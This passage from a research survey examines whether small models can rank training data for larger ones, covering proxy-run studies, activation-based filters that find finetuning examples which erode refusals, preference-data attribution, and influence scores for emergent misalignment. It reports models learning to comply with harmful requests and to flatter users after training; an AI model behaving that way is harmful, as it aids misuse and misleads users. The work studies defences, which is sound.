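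None of these studies varied the target's size while keeping the data and the method fixed. The target had 124 million parameters in Korbak and colleagues' study, 1.7 billion in the studies by Maini and colleagues and by Sam and colleagues, and 6.9 billion in *Alignment Pretraining*. None tested a small scoring model on a much larger target either, since Detoxify was the same size as its target, Qwen was four times the size of its target, and the blocklist is not a model. Kyle O'Brien, who worked on *Alignment Pretraining*, calls the gain from filtering modest and says researchers still need to find out whether self-fulfilling misalignment grows or shrinks in larger models. His team has since begun midtraining experiments on a model with 120 billion parameters.

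## Small training runs that compare whole datasets

Researchers have trained models of many sizes on the same datasets and checked whether the datasets rank in the same order for general ability at every size. They have not done this for values. Developers assume that the ranking stays the same whenever they use proxy runs to choose a dataset or set a filter's threshold.

### How to grade a ranking

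*Decision accuracy* is the share of all pairs of datasets that the small models rank in the same order as the large ones. Guessing gives 50%. Without ties, Kendall's rank correlation equals twice the decision accuracy minus 1, which puts it on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman's rank correlation also accounts for how far each dataset's rank differs between the small and large models.

Both measures can look good when the developer's choice is bad. Suppose a developer compares four datasets, with these invented test scores:

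| Dataset | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | 60 |
| B | 33 | 54 |
| C | 28 | 50 |
| D | 27 | 45 |

The small models rank five of the six pairs correctly, for a decision accuracy of 83% and a Spearman correlation of 0.8. Their one error is to rank B above A, so the developer trains the large model on B and gets a score of 54 instead of 60. If the small models had swapped C and D instead, both measures would be the same, but the developer would have chosen A and got the 60.

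*Top-k regret* measures this loss. The developer trains the large model on the small models' k favourite datasets and keeps the best result. The regret is

R_k = max over all i of y_i − max over i in S_k of y_i,

where y_i is the large model's score with dataset i and S_k is the set of k favourites. In the example, R₁ is 6 and R₂ is 0. A second large training run would have avoided the loss, at twice the compute.

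### DataDecide

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, is the largest public test of proxy runs. The researchers pretrained models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. Training the resulting 1,050 models took about 820,000 hours on H100 GPUs. The corpora include C4, FineWeb-Edu, versions of Dolma without code or Reddit posts, and web text filtered with various quality classifiers and thresholds. Some of the comparisons are therefore ones a developer faces when choosing a scoring model.

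The true order of the corpora was their ranking by the 1-billion-parameter models' average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. Models with 150 million parameters ordered about 80% of the pairs of corpora correctly, and training one takes about 2% of the compute for a 1-billion-parameter model. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, so the smaller models put about 60 in the wrong order.

The researchers also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to the results at several sizes and extrapolating it to the largest. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the corpora at one size. This is a little surprising, because a ranking at one size can't show that a corpus that starts behind will later overtake another. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the trends cross, but found it hard to tell real crossings from noise.

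Tests differed widely in how much compute it took to predict the ranking of the corpora. For the easier ARC questions, results from models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target predicted the ranking well. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, needed far more compute. SocialIQA, which is about social situations, was hard to predict at every size. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only results from unfinished runs of the 1-billion-parameter target models predicted the final order better than chance.

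Small models are more informative if researchers measure the probability a model gives the correct answer instead of counting its correct answers. Suppose a corpus raises that probability from 5% to 15%, while a wrong answer stays at 40%. The model still gets the question wrong, so its accuracy doesn't change. With the probability measure, decision accuracy on two coding tests rose from about chance to 80%. It also passed 80% on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, using 0.01% of the target model's compute.

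Decision accuracy on two mathematics tests stayed near chance with either measure. It passed 80% only when the researchers also judged the 1-billion-parameter models by probability, but a developer mostly wants to know whether the large model will solve the problems.

A test can rank corpora only if its score varies more between corpora than between repeated runs on the same corpus. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that averaging a model's scores over several checkpoints reduces noise and improves predictions of large models' results from small models.

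### The learning rate can reverse a ranking

Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for all 25 corpora at a given size. That seems fair, but Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that it answers the wrong question. Once a developer has chosen a dataset for a large model, its engineers tune the settings to suit that dataset. The best dataset is therefore the one with the lowest error after tuning,

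argmin over i of [min over λ of L(D_i, λ)],

where L is the large model's prediction error, D_i is a dataset and λ is a combination of settings.

The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, is the setting that matters most. Wang and colleagues trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM and on a version with stricter removal of repetitive text. DCLM gave better results on both prediction error and benchmarks at one ordinary learning rate, but the stricter version did better on both at a slightly higher rate.

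They explain the reversal by looking at a single training step. With learning rate η, the step changes the error on held-out text by approximately

ΔL ≈ −ηa + ½η²b.

Here a measures how well the gradient of the training data lines up with the gradient of the held-out text, and b measures how sharply the error curves along the step. Suppose dataset A has a = 3 and b = 40, while dataset B has a = 2 and b = 10. At a learning rate of 0.01, A reduces the error by 0.028 and B by about 0.020, so A looks better. At 0.1, the reductions are 0.10 for A and 0.15 for B, so B looks better, because A's extra curvature now outweighs its better alignment.

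Their remedy is to train the small models with a learning rate of about 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶, instead of the usual rate of around 3 × 10⁻⁴. The curvature term then almost vanishes and the ranking depends on alignment. A model trained this way learns slowly and would be useless as a product, but the developer only needs it for the comparison.

Wang and colleagues also prove a version of this for random-feature models, which compute many fixed, randomly chosen features of their input and learn only how much weight to give each one. Training changes such a model's error through a steady drift, which reflects the real difference between two datasets, and through random variation from the examples drawn. If the model has enough features and the learning rate is low enough, the drift very probably outweighs the variation, and the model then ranks the two datasets as an infinitely wide model would. Wang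 and colleagues treat the infinitely wide model as a stand-in for a large, well-tuned one. The proof doesn't cover language models, which learn their features during training.

### Results over 23 datasets

The experiments used 23 datasets: ten mixtures of sources from the Pile, three web corpora, six blends of higher- and lower-quality web text, and four versions of DCLM with different rules for removing repetition. The target models had 774 million and 1 billion parameters, and the researchers tuned each model's settings for each dataset. They completed more than 20,000 training runs.

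The rank correlation between the small models and the 774-million-parameter target was below 0.75 at ordinary learning rates and above 0.92 at very low ones, for all three kinds of small model. Very low rates also reduced top-k regret, which is the increase in the large model's prediction error from choosing only among the k datasets that the small models ranked highest. At ordinary rates and a small k, this increase could exceed 0.25, more than the gap between the best and worst datasets in many sets of candidates.

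Other settings, such as the batch size, mattered much less. The low rates also saved compute, because after about a quarter of a run the small models' ranking already had a correlation above 0.95 with the tuned target's.

One web corpus comes with its pages sorted by how well a simple language model trained on Wikipedia could predict them. Wang and colleagues compared six mixtures of its well-predicted and badly predicted pages. At a high learning rate, the mixture with 70% well-predicted pages looked best. After tuning, the mixture with 50% was better by more than 0.05. A developer who relied on the high learning rate would have filtered too strictly.

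The researchers also tested their explanation directly. At low learning rates, ranking the datasets by the alignment between training and held-out gradients gave almost the same order in the 125-million- and 774-million-parameter models (correlation above 0.98). At higher learning rates, the small model's alignment still predicted the tuned target model's ranking fairly well (correlation about 0.88), even where the small model's actual error hardly predicted it.

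Alignment mostly reflects how similar the training text is to the held-out text. That makes it a good guide to prediction error on the Pile, the study's main measure, especially since ten of the 23 datasets were mixtures of the Pile. The low rates also improved the rankings on nearly all five benchmarks, so their benefit isn't limited to predicting the Pile. However, every model went through its data only once, and the largest was no bigger than those in *DataDecide*.

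### When model size itself changes the order

A better learning rate can't prevent reversals caused by the size of the target model. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) varied how many times models trained on a small set of text derived from Wikipedia. At 35 million parameters, 36 repetitions gave a lower error than 24, but at 80 million, little more than twice the size, 24 repetitions were better by 0.139 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of prediction error).

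*InfoLaw* (2026) found a similar shift in how much high-quality text to use. For the same number of training tokens, small models did best with a high share of it, while larger ones gained more from diversity. This fits the evidence that larger runs need looser quality filters. The paper fits a formula to predict how the best mixture changes with size. For a model of 1.2 billion parameters, the predicted errors for 25 new mixtures had a Pearson correlation of 0.76 with the measured ones.

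The same may be true of finetuning data. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) ranked selected finetuning sets using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, and found a rank correlation of 0.82. The researchers made only this one check, and they treat the small model's ranking as approximate.

### From datasets to single examples

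A scoring model has to rank single documents or examples, which is harder than comparing whole datasets with a proxy run. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) studied both problems.

One study trained language models of various sizes on ten datasets and measured their prediction error on six kinds of text. The errors of 57-million-parameter models were closely correlated with those of 760-million-parameter models, which took 175 times as much compute. On two multiple-choice tests, the small models' prediction errors were informative about the larger models' errors even though the small models' answers were no better than guesses. For the smallest models, which used 1/370 as much compute as the largest, the correlation stayed high on four of the six kinds of text but fell on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions.

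The ten collections were very different. They included books, Wikipedia, Markdown files and a set of web pages chosen to be as unhelpful as possible. Ranking them with small models should be easier than ranking two datasets made with the same filter at different thresholds.

To study single training examples, Khaddaj and colleagues gave each example i a weight τ_i for its effect on one test item, which they estimated from gradients. The predicted error after training on a subset D is then the sum of the weights,

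f(D) = Σ τ_i over all i in D.

Researchers trained models on many random subsets and computed the rank correlation between predicted and actual errors. Because this requires so many training runs, they did it only with image classifiers. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, weights from the largest model had a correlation of 0.21, and weights from models 1,000 times smaller had 0.19. Using a small model reduced accuracy only slightly, but even the largest model's weights weren't very accurate.

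For language, the evidence is less direct. The researchers used models of various sizes to choose training text for a 760-million-parameter model, then measured its accuracy on two tests. Every selection beat random text, including the one by a 125-million-parameter model. But the advantage started to shrink once the selecting model's training compute fell to about a quarter of the target's, whereas a 175-fold gap had been no problem for comparing whole datasets. An average over a whole dataset can hide many errors about single documents, so a proxy run's success is weak evidence that a scoring model of the same size will pick the right documents.

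There is also an older result for finetuning examples. Mekala, Nguyen and Shang (2024), in *Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data*, measured how hard each example is for a model to learn. If P₀ is the model's perplexity on the example before finetuning, P₁ after one pass through the data and P_n at the end, the score is

(P₀ − P₁) / (P₀ − P_n).

A low score means the model learned little of the example on the first pass. A 350-million-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter one from the same family ranked 76% of pairs of examples in the same order, a Kendall correlation of 0.52. With a 6.7-billion-parameter scoring model, agreement rose to about 85% on one dataset and 88% on another. GPT-3.5 judged the 13B model slightly better at following instructions after training on the tenth of a dataset that the 350M model scored as hardest than after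 training on all of it.

Mekala and colleagues found that the two models' selections overlapped less when the selected share of the data was smaller, and they recommend a larger scoring model for that case. Part of the drop is expected, because small random subsets also overlap less than large ones. But a developer who wants to remove the worst 1% of a dataset depends entirely on the top of the ranking, which can be wrong even when the correlation over the whole dataset is good.

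### Abilities that small models lack

Proxy runs are poorly suited to testing abilities that small models lack. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MATH500, a set of hard mathematics problems. Models with 13 and 32 billion parameters improved steadily as they trained on more data, while the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model fluctuated and tended to fall.

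Their method, rBridge, doesn't ask the small model to solve anything. A much stronger model first writes out its reasoning for each problem. The small model then reads this text, and the researchers record how well it predicts each token. The error for token i is

w_i · (−log p_i),

where p_i is the probability the small model gives the token and w_i is higher for tokens the strong model was more confident about. The weights are meant to make important steps count for more than formatting. A model that can't solve a problem may still find the right next step more plausible after training on better data.

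On the 25 *DataDecide* corpora, rBridge reached a decision accuracy of 80.8% with models with fewer than 100 million parameters. The best alternative needed at least 100 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy. But these results are averaged over two fairly easy tests, because the 1.2-billion-parameter target models are also too weak for hard mathematics.

To test harder problems, Koh and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter model to predict a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on six benchmarks. On average, a curve fitted to the rBridge score accounted for 87% of the variation in the large model's accuracy, compared with 30% for a curve fitted to the small model's own accuracy. Using the strong model's text without the weights gave nearly the same result as the full rBridge score. When the target model had 32 billion parameters, the rBridge curve accounted for 83% of the variation.

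These comparisons varied the amount of training text from one corpus, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens. They show that rBridge can predict the benefit of more data, but not that it can choose between datasets. The only test of that was small, with two datasets and a 7-billion-parameter target model. rBridge identified the better dataset on all five benchmarks, but always picking the first dataset would have been correct on four of them.

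*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs even less compute. It also has small models read a stronger model's reasoning. Its best measure for this purpose counts how often the next token is among the small model's top five predictions, with more weight on common tokens. Using models of just 4 million parameters and about 1/100,000 of the target model's compute, this measure got more than 85% of the *DataDecide* pairs right. That result may be optimistic, because the researchers picked the measure from a library of 80 after seeing how well each did on these corpora.

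Patel and colleagues also ranked 18 finished models from six families by their reasoning ability. rBridge's ranking had a correlation of 0.33 with the true order, so a measure that works for comparing datasets within one family may not work across families. A combination of their own measures reached 0.81 on tests they hadn't used to fit it. They know of no collection like *DataDecide* for reasoning, so nobody can yet check properly whether small models rank reasoning datasets correctly.

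### Toxicity, honesty and misalignment

These studies measured prediction error, accuracy on tests of knowledge, reasoning and code, and in one case how well a model follows ordinary instructions. None of them measured toxicity, honesty or misalignment. Khaddaj and colleagues mention, as an example question, whether removing a data source makes a model more toxic, but they didn't test it.

Researchers could fill the gap for toxicity without pretraining anything, because the *DataDecide* models are public. They could have all the models continue the same prompts, rank the corpora by how toxic the continuations are, and check whether the order holds from one model size to the next. It would probably hold fairly well, because even small models can write abuse, and how often they do depends heavily on how much of it they were trained on. But the ranking would only apply to models without further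 training. Li and colleagues' 4chan model was more toxic than their clean model at first, but less toxic after steering.

The 80% figure should not carry over to a behaviour that appears only in larger models. On BoolQ, the closest comparison, the small models were all near chance, so their ranking of datasets was mostly noise. Using weak models to rank finetuning sets for emergent misalignment would probably fail in the same way, but the failure would be harder to notice because a near-zero rate of misalignment could be mistaken for evidence that the data is safe.

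A lower learning rate removes reversals caused by the training settings, but it can't make a small model show a behaviour that it is unable to learn. The proof for random-feature models doesn't help either, because their features are fixed in advance, and a behaviour that emerges with size may depend on features that only large models learn.

The idea behind rBridge is more promising. Researchers could write misaligned answers and measure the probability a small model assigns to them, even if the model would never produce one. However, while a good model should assign a high probability to a correct proof, it may assign one to a villain's reply simply because it has become better at predicting fiction. Comparing the probabilities of an aligned and a misaligned answer to the same question would reduce this effect, but it would not close the gap between answers and actions that OpenAI found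 in its midtraining experiment.

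## Finetuning data scored from a model's internal activations

Finetuning on harmless data can make a model much more likely to help with harmful requests. In their June 2026 paper *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers by an OpenAI model. The attack success rate on DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests, rose from 11% to 62%. Finetuning on Dolly, a collection that Databricks employees wrote by hand, raised it to about 80%.

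To find the examples responsible, several groups have scored each one by the activations it produces in a model, which requires no training run.

### What a content filter misses

Zhang and colleagues compared their score, which measures how far an example pushes the model towards compliance, with Llama Guard 3, a widely used classifier for harmful text. Llama Guard 3 scores each example by how likely it is to be unsafe. They ranked the Dolly examples by each score, then finetuned three models on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples and, separately, on the 1,000 lowest-scoring. The table gives attack success on DirectHarm4 in percent.

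| Model | Random 1,000 | Llama Guard, highest | Llama Guard, lowest | Compliance score, highest | Compliance score, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 37.0 | 82.5 | 66.8 | 91.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5 | 40.8 | 55.3 | 84.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.8 | 80.0 | 51.0 | 83.5 | 10.2 |

Llama Guard found damaging examples, but a low score from it did not mean an example was safe. For Llama 3.1, the examples it rated safest did more damage than those it rated most dangerous. However, the figures for random examples may be too low. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, trained the same three models on random samples of a thousand Dolly examples with nearly the same settings and measured 50 to 55%. Compared with those figures, Llama Guard's safest examples were about as harmful as random ones.

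The damaging examples stand out more for their form than their subject. Li and colleagues' method, LARF, ranked Alpaca examples by risk for Llama 3.1. Of the riskiest thousand, 872 had answers formatted as lists, compared with 276 in an average thousand, and the answers were two and a half times as long as average. Zhang and colleagues found that brainstorming and open questions scored high, while classification and extracting facts from a passage scored low. One of their riskiest examples asks for quick ways to lose all your money, and the answer suggests roulette and high-stakes blackjack.

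A likely reason is that a safety-trained model usually refuses a harmful request in a sentence or two, so training on long, eager answers pushes it towards complying. Zhang and colleagues compared a model's activations before and after finetuning and found that the finetuned model still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The change was mainly in how strongly its activations pointed towards complying.

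### Directions for traits

Much of this work builds on *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which used directions in a model's activations to monitor character traits and find training data associated with them. To get a direction for a trait such as flattery, a researcher collects answers that show the trait and answers that don't, preferably to the same questions. The researcher runs both groups through the model, averages the activations at one layer within each group, and subtracts the average for answers without the trait from the average for answers with it. The result, scaled to length 1, is the trait direction v.

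Scoring the training answer alone would be misleading, because the model may already answer that way. A better score is the *projection difference*,

(h(x, y) − h(x, y₀)) · v,

where x is the request, y is the training answer, y₀ is the answer the model would have given by itself, and h is the average activation over an answer. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), the training answer's activation is (5, 5) and that of the model's own answer is (4, 3). The difference is (1, 2) and the score is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. If the model would have flattered the user just as much without training, the score is about zero.

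Zhang and colleagues use this score with compliance as the trait. They get v from 100 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. Because generating the model's own answer to every training request takes a lot of compute, they replace h(x, y₀) with the activation at the last token of the request.

They checked this shortcut on seven datasets by comparing average scores with GPT-4's ratings of how fully the answers complied. The correlation was above 0.9 for all three models. This is evidence that the scores agree with GPT-4's ratings, but not that they predict how finetuning on the data affects a model. The test was also fairly easy, because the answers in two of the datasets were stock phrases such as "I cannot comply with that".

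LARF scores training examples from a model's activations rather than from the model's own answer. It separately averages the activations of 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers. Each example's score is its cosine similarity to the harmful average minus its cosine similarity to the refusal average. To choose the layer, Li and colleagues strengthened and weakened each layer in turn and counted how often the model refused harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill time". They used the layer with the largest effect on refusals.

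### Extremes and removal tests

Finetuning on examples from opposite ends of these rankings produces very different attack success rates. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, attacks on Llama 3.1 succeeded 3.5% of the time before finetuning. The rate rose to 39% after finetuning on the thousand Alpaca examples LARF ranked riskiest and to 18.5% after a random thousand, and it fell to 0% after the safest thousand.

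Some of this difference may come from the length of the answers. The thousand Dolly examples that LARF ranks as safest for Llama 3 have answers averaging 14 tokens. A model finetuned on them for three epochs will probably write very short answers, which have little room for harmful instructions. Neither paper tried ranking the examples by length alone, so it isn't clear how much the activations add beyond length.

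Removing risky data from a larger set had less effect. When Zhang and colleagues removed the riskiest fifth of 10,000 Dolly examples, attack success on DirectHarm4 fell from 79% to 60% for Llama 3, compared with 13% before finetuning. Results on Alpaca were better, with attack success for Qwen2.5 falling from 62% to 27%. These comparisons had no control in which a random fifth was removed.

Li and colleagues did include that control, using three specialized datasets on code, medicine and mathematics. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, attack success was 0 to 6 percentage points lower with LARF than with random removal. A fifth of the data rarely seems to cause most of the damage, so a score that separates the extremes very well can still be a weak filter.

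In all these experiments, which used models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the model that scored the data was also the model being finetuned. The experiments therefore tested how the scored data affected that same model, but not whether one model's scores can be used to choose data for another.

### Averaging over three scoring models

In July 2026, Wu, Qi and colleagues published a different method, also called *DataShield*, that was designed to transfer across models. It scores data with three models and uses the result to filter the data for other models.

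It also replaces the single direction with a *subspace* spanned by several directions. Refusing to write malware and refusing to write hate speech may produce different activations, and averaging them can blur the difference. Wu and colleagues use 100 harmful requests, five from each of 20 categories, and pair each request with a refusal and a compliant answer. For each answer, they join the activations from three layers into one vector h. They define the safe subspace by the 16 perpendicular directions that capture the most of the refusal vectors' squared length, and they build the unsafe subspace from the compliant answers in the same way.

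The score of a training example is the share of its squared length that lies in the unsafe subspace minus the share that lies in the safe one:

s(h) = ‖Uᵀh‖² / ‖h‖² − ‖Sᵀh‖² / ‖h‖²,

where the columns of U and S are the unsafe and safe directions. For h = (3, 4, 0), the squared length is 9 + 16 = 25. If the first axis is the unsafe subspace and the second is the safe one, the score is 9/25 − 16/25 = 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, so the example leans towards safety. Real scores are much closer together. On Alpaca they average 0.032, and the riskiest fifth starts at 0.047. This may be because the two subspaces share many directions, which cancel out in the subtraction.

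The scoring models are Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Their scores can be averaged, but their activations can't because they mean different things in each model. If each model's score is the true risk plus an error shared by all the models and an independent error with variance σ², averaging K models reduces the variance of the independent error to σ²/K but leaves the shared error unchanged. Adding a fourth model lowered average attack success only from 13.38% to 13.08%, which is consistent with this explanation. The scoring models are also similar in size, so they could all miss effects that appear only in larger models.

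Wu and colleagues removed the riskiest fifth of the data and finetuned four target models on the rest, none of which had been used for scoring. The table shows attack success in percent on HEx-PHI, a third set of harmful requests, after finetuning on Alpaca. SOT, the best of the earlier filters they tested, compares the data with sets of safe and harmful examples.

| Target | All data | Random fifth removed | SOT | DataShield |
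|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 11.4 |
| Gemma3-12B | 24.2 | 22.1 | 12.5 | 8.8 |
| Phi3-medium | 62.0 | 59.1 | 25.1 | 17.2 |
| Gemma2-27B | 44.1 | 41.8 | 21.6 | 16.1 |

The filtered models followed ordinary instructions nearly as well as those trained on all the data. In another test with Phi3-medium, removing the riskiest 10% of the data lowered attack success to 28.7%, while removing a random 80% lowered it only to 33.1%. The evidence of an effect is much stronger than in the earlier papers, and the scoring models had no prior exposure to the targets.

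It is less clear which part of the method improves the results. Wu and colleagues report that subspaces work much better than average directions, for example lowering attack success for Gemma3 on Dolly from 18.1% to 5.5%. But their figures for average directions are identical to their figures for LARF, for all three targets and both sets of harmful requests. If that row is LARF, which scores with a single model, the comparison changes both the number of scoring models and the type of score, so it can't separate their effects.

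A second version of the method keeps every training example but masks the riskiest fifth of the text segments, so that the model doesn't learn to write them. This worked about as well as removing whole examples. In one published answer, which lists the partners of a venture capital firm, the masked segments are mostly surnames. A person couldn't tell whether these masks were right by reading them, so only training results can justify them.

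### How much a borrowed score loses

Wu and colleagues also tested earlier methods with scores from another model and with scores from the target itself. Comparing the two gives a direct estimate of how much worse a method performs when its scores come from another model. The table shows attack success on HEx-PHI after finetuning on Dolly, averaged over the four targets. TOSS masks individual tokens based on scores from a pair of reference models.

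| Method | Scored without the target | Scored with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Random fifth removed | 38.5 | |
| LARF | 22.5 | 17.2 |
| SOT | 21.2 | 16.3 |
| DataShield, removal | 10.6 | |
| Random masking | 44.3 | |
| TOSS, masking | 41.1 | 20.3 |
| DataShield, masking | 9.5 | |

LARF and SOT kept about three quarters of their benefit when a model other than the target model scored the data. TOSS lost nearly all of its benefit, probably because models split text into tokens differently, so a mask made for one model lines up poorly with another's tokens. DataShield avoids this problem by masking segments of the original text. Even with scores from another model, it did better than the earlier methods did with scores from the target model, so a better scoring method can matter more than scoring with the target model.

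In an appendix, Wu and colleagues test how much the choice of scoring model matters by running four earlier methods with scores from either Qwen2.5 or Mistral, on all four targets and two sets of harmful requests. Qwen2.5's scores gave the better result in all 32 comparisons, by 2.5 to 3.5 points. The gap was nearly constant across targets, which suggests that Qwen2.5 was just the better scoring model. Wu and colleagues instead take the result as evidence that a single model's scores transfer unevenly, but if scores suited some targets and not others, the gap should have varied from target to target.

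They also measured how far four scoring models agreed on the riskiest fifth of the data. The average overlap between two models' selections, as a share of all the examples that either selected, was 0.51 on Alpaca and 0.42 on Dolly. An overlap of 0.51 means that two models share about two thirds of their selections. They call these overlaps low, although two random selections would overlap by only 0.11. The models agreed much less on the order, with an average rank correlation of 0.08 on Alpaca and 0.22 on Dolly.

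Transfer to much larger targets was weaker. On Dolly, removing the flagged examples reduced attack success by 69 to 76% relative to random removal for the four original targets. The reduction was 49% for Qwen2.5-72B, from 19.3% to 9.8%, and 37% for Llama 3 70B, from 52.1% to 32.7%. These two models belong to the same families as two of the scoring models, which should have made transfer easier. Two large targets are too few to establish that size is the reason, but the result is a reason not to assume that a filter tested at 27 billion parameters will work as well at 70 billion.

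Li and colleagues also tried LARF on large models, using medical questions. Attack success fell from 26.3% to 20.3% for Qwen2.5-72B but by less than one point for Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3 70B. Li and colleagues don't state which model scored the data. The 70B and 72B results resemble those for smaller models of the same families on the same data, where LARF lowered attack success by 5.3 points for Qwen2.5 7B and half a point for Llama 3 8B. So the weak result for Llama 3 70B may have more to do with the data or the model family than with size.

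A developer can often avoid the problem for finetuning data by scoring it with the target model. Wu and colleagues took 64 minutes to score about 14,000 Dolly examples with their three small models, while LARF took 133 minutes with the 27-billion-parameter target. Saving about an hour doesn't justify accepting a less reliable filter. Scores from other models make more sense when someone publishes a filtered dataset for many models, or when the target doesn't exist yet.

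### Tracing a behaviour back to preference data

Activation scores can also help after training has gone wrong. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its last finetuning stages include direct preference optimization on 378,000 pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Before this stage, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards it still refused the plain request, but it complied 95% of the time when the request ended with a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

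Xiao and Aranguri found 150 requests that brought out this behaviour. For each request, they ran the newer and older models' answers through the older model and subtracted the activations of the older model's answer from those of the newer model's answer. They averaged these differences to get the probe. To score each preference pair, they subtracted the activations of the rejected answer from those of the accepted one and computed the cosine similarity between this difference and the probe. In the pairs with the highest scores, the accepted answer complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected one refused.

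They then removed the 30,000 highest-scored pairs, 8% of the data, and repeated the preference training. The behaviour became 63% less common, a larger reduction than with either a gradient-based score or a language model that rated each answer's toxicity. Those two methods did better than the probe when only a few pairs were removed, so they were better at finding the very worst data. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in the 30,000 pairs reduced the behaviour by 78% but slightly lowered the model's mathematics performance.

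Goodfire puts the cost of scoring with the probe at about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the toxicity ratings. The $30 excludes the work of building the probe. To find the 150 requests, Xiao and Aranguri generated about 3.2 million answers, more than four times as many as the toxicity method had to rate, and had GPT-5-mini score them. A developer who already has examples of the unwanted behaviour could skip most of this work.

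The probe depends on answers from a model that has already learned the behaviour, so researchers can use it to explain a bad training run but not to prevent the first one. Xiao and Aranguri also retrained the same model that scored the data. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 shows the behaviour even more strongly, but they didn't retrain it on data filtered with the smaller model's scores, which would have been a good test of whether the scores transfer.

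### Predicting what preference training will teach

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (June 2026) describes a way to find such problems before training, without knowing what to look for. The developer runs the preference data through the model they are about to train, and a sparse autoencoder breaks the model's activations into features. Features that are consistently stronger in accepted answers than in rejected ones are candidates for what the model will learn. Goodfire reports that these predictions account for 90% of the variation in what the models learned (R² = 0.9). This result concerns behaviours summed over a dataset, so it doesn't show how accurately the method scores individual pairs.

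Most of the case studies use Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs for newer OLMo models. Preference training on Dolci made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, and Goodfire traced this partly to pairs where the accepted answer went along with a harmful request because it was framed as fiction. Other clusters of pairs led models to invent links to authoritative-looking sources and to praise users for nonsensical theories of physics. One cluster consisted of fan fiction about fish dying from the smell when characters pass gas in a pond. Nobody would have written a test for that cluster, so finding it shows an advantage over methods that start from a known trait.

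The paper behind this account, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, treats filtering as one of several ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted feature. Preference training in effect maximizes a reward r, which includes everything that distinguishes accepted from rejected answers. If s measures how strongly an answer y to request x shows the unwanted feature, a developer can train on

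r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ s(x, y)

instead, where λ sets the size of the correction. The model then gains nothing from the feature itself but can still learn from the rest of the pair. Removing the pair loses both.

Bhalla and colleagues tested this by planting five traits in the training data of Llama 3.1 8B, including overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts for ordinary finetuning and created new pairs for 5% of the prompts for preference training. Correcting the reward reduced the traits fairly reliably. So did steering the model towards the trait during training or adding an instruction to show it, since the steering or instruction reduced the pressure on the model to learn the trait as a general habit. Filtering out individual tokens worked less well for broad traits because they are spread over the whole answer.

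Planted traits are easier to remove than natural ones, because the researchers know what they added. On the real data, Goodfire restored the models' refusals while keeping most of the gain in general performance, but it only partly reduced the invented links and the flattery about physics, so predicting a behaviour from the data is evidently easier than preventing it. Goodfire is building the method into a commercial product and has tested it on models of up to 70 billion parameters. But it used each model's own activations to make the predictions for that model, so the experiments don't show whether features found in an 8-billion-parameter model would predict what a 70-billion-parameter model learns.

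## Influence scores for harmful advice, carried from one model to another

An influence score is computed from one model's gradients, so it might poorly predict how the same example affects another model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) tested this for emergent misalignment by using influence scores from one model to filter finetuning data for another.

### How an influence score works

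Let φ(θ) measure how badly a model with parameters θ behaves. The influence of a training example is the rate at which φ would change if the example counted slightly more in training.

Suppose finetuning has found the parameters that minimize J(θ), the average prediction error on the dataset. Now give example i a small extra weight ε. If the error on that example is ℓᵢ(θ), the new minimum is where

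∇J(θ) + ε∇ℓᵢ(θ) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, shows how the minimum moves:

H · dθ/dε + ∇ℓᵢ = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ.

H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the error curves in each direction. By the chain rule, the influence of the example is then

dφ/dε = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ.

The gradient ∇φ shows which parameter changes strengthen the bad behaviour, and −∇ℓᵢ shows which way the example pushes the parameters. The curvature correction, H⁻¹, shrinks the push in directions where the error curves steeply, because moving far in those directions would make the model much worse at predicting the rest of the dataset.

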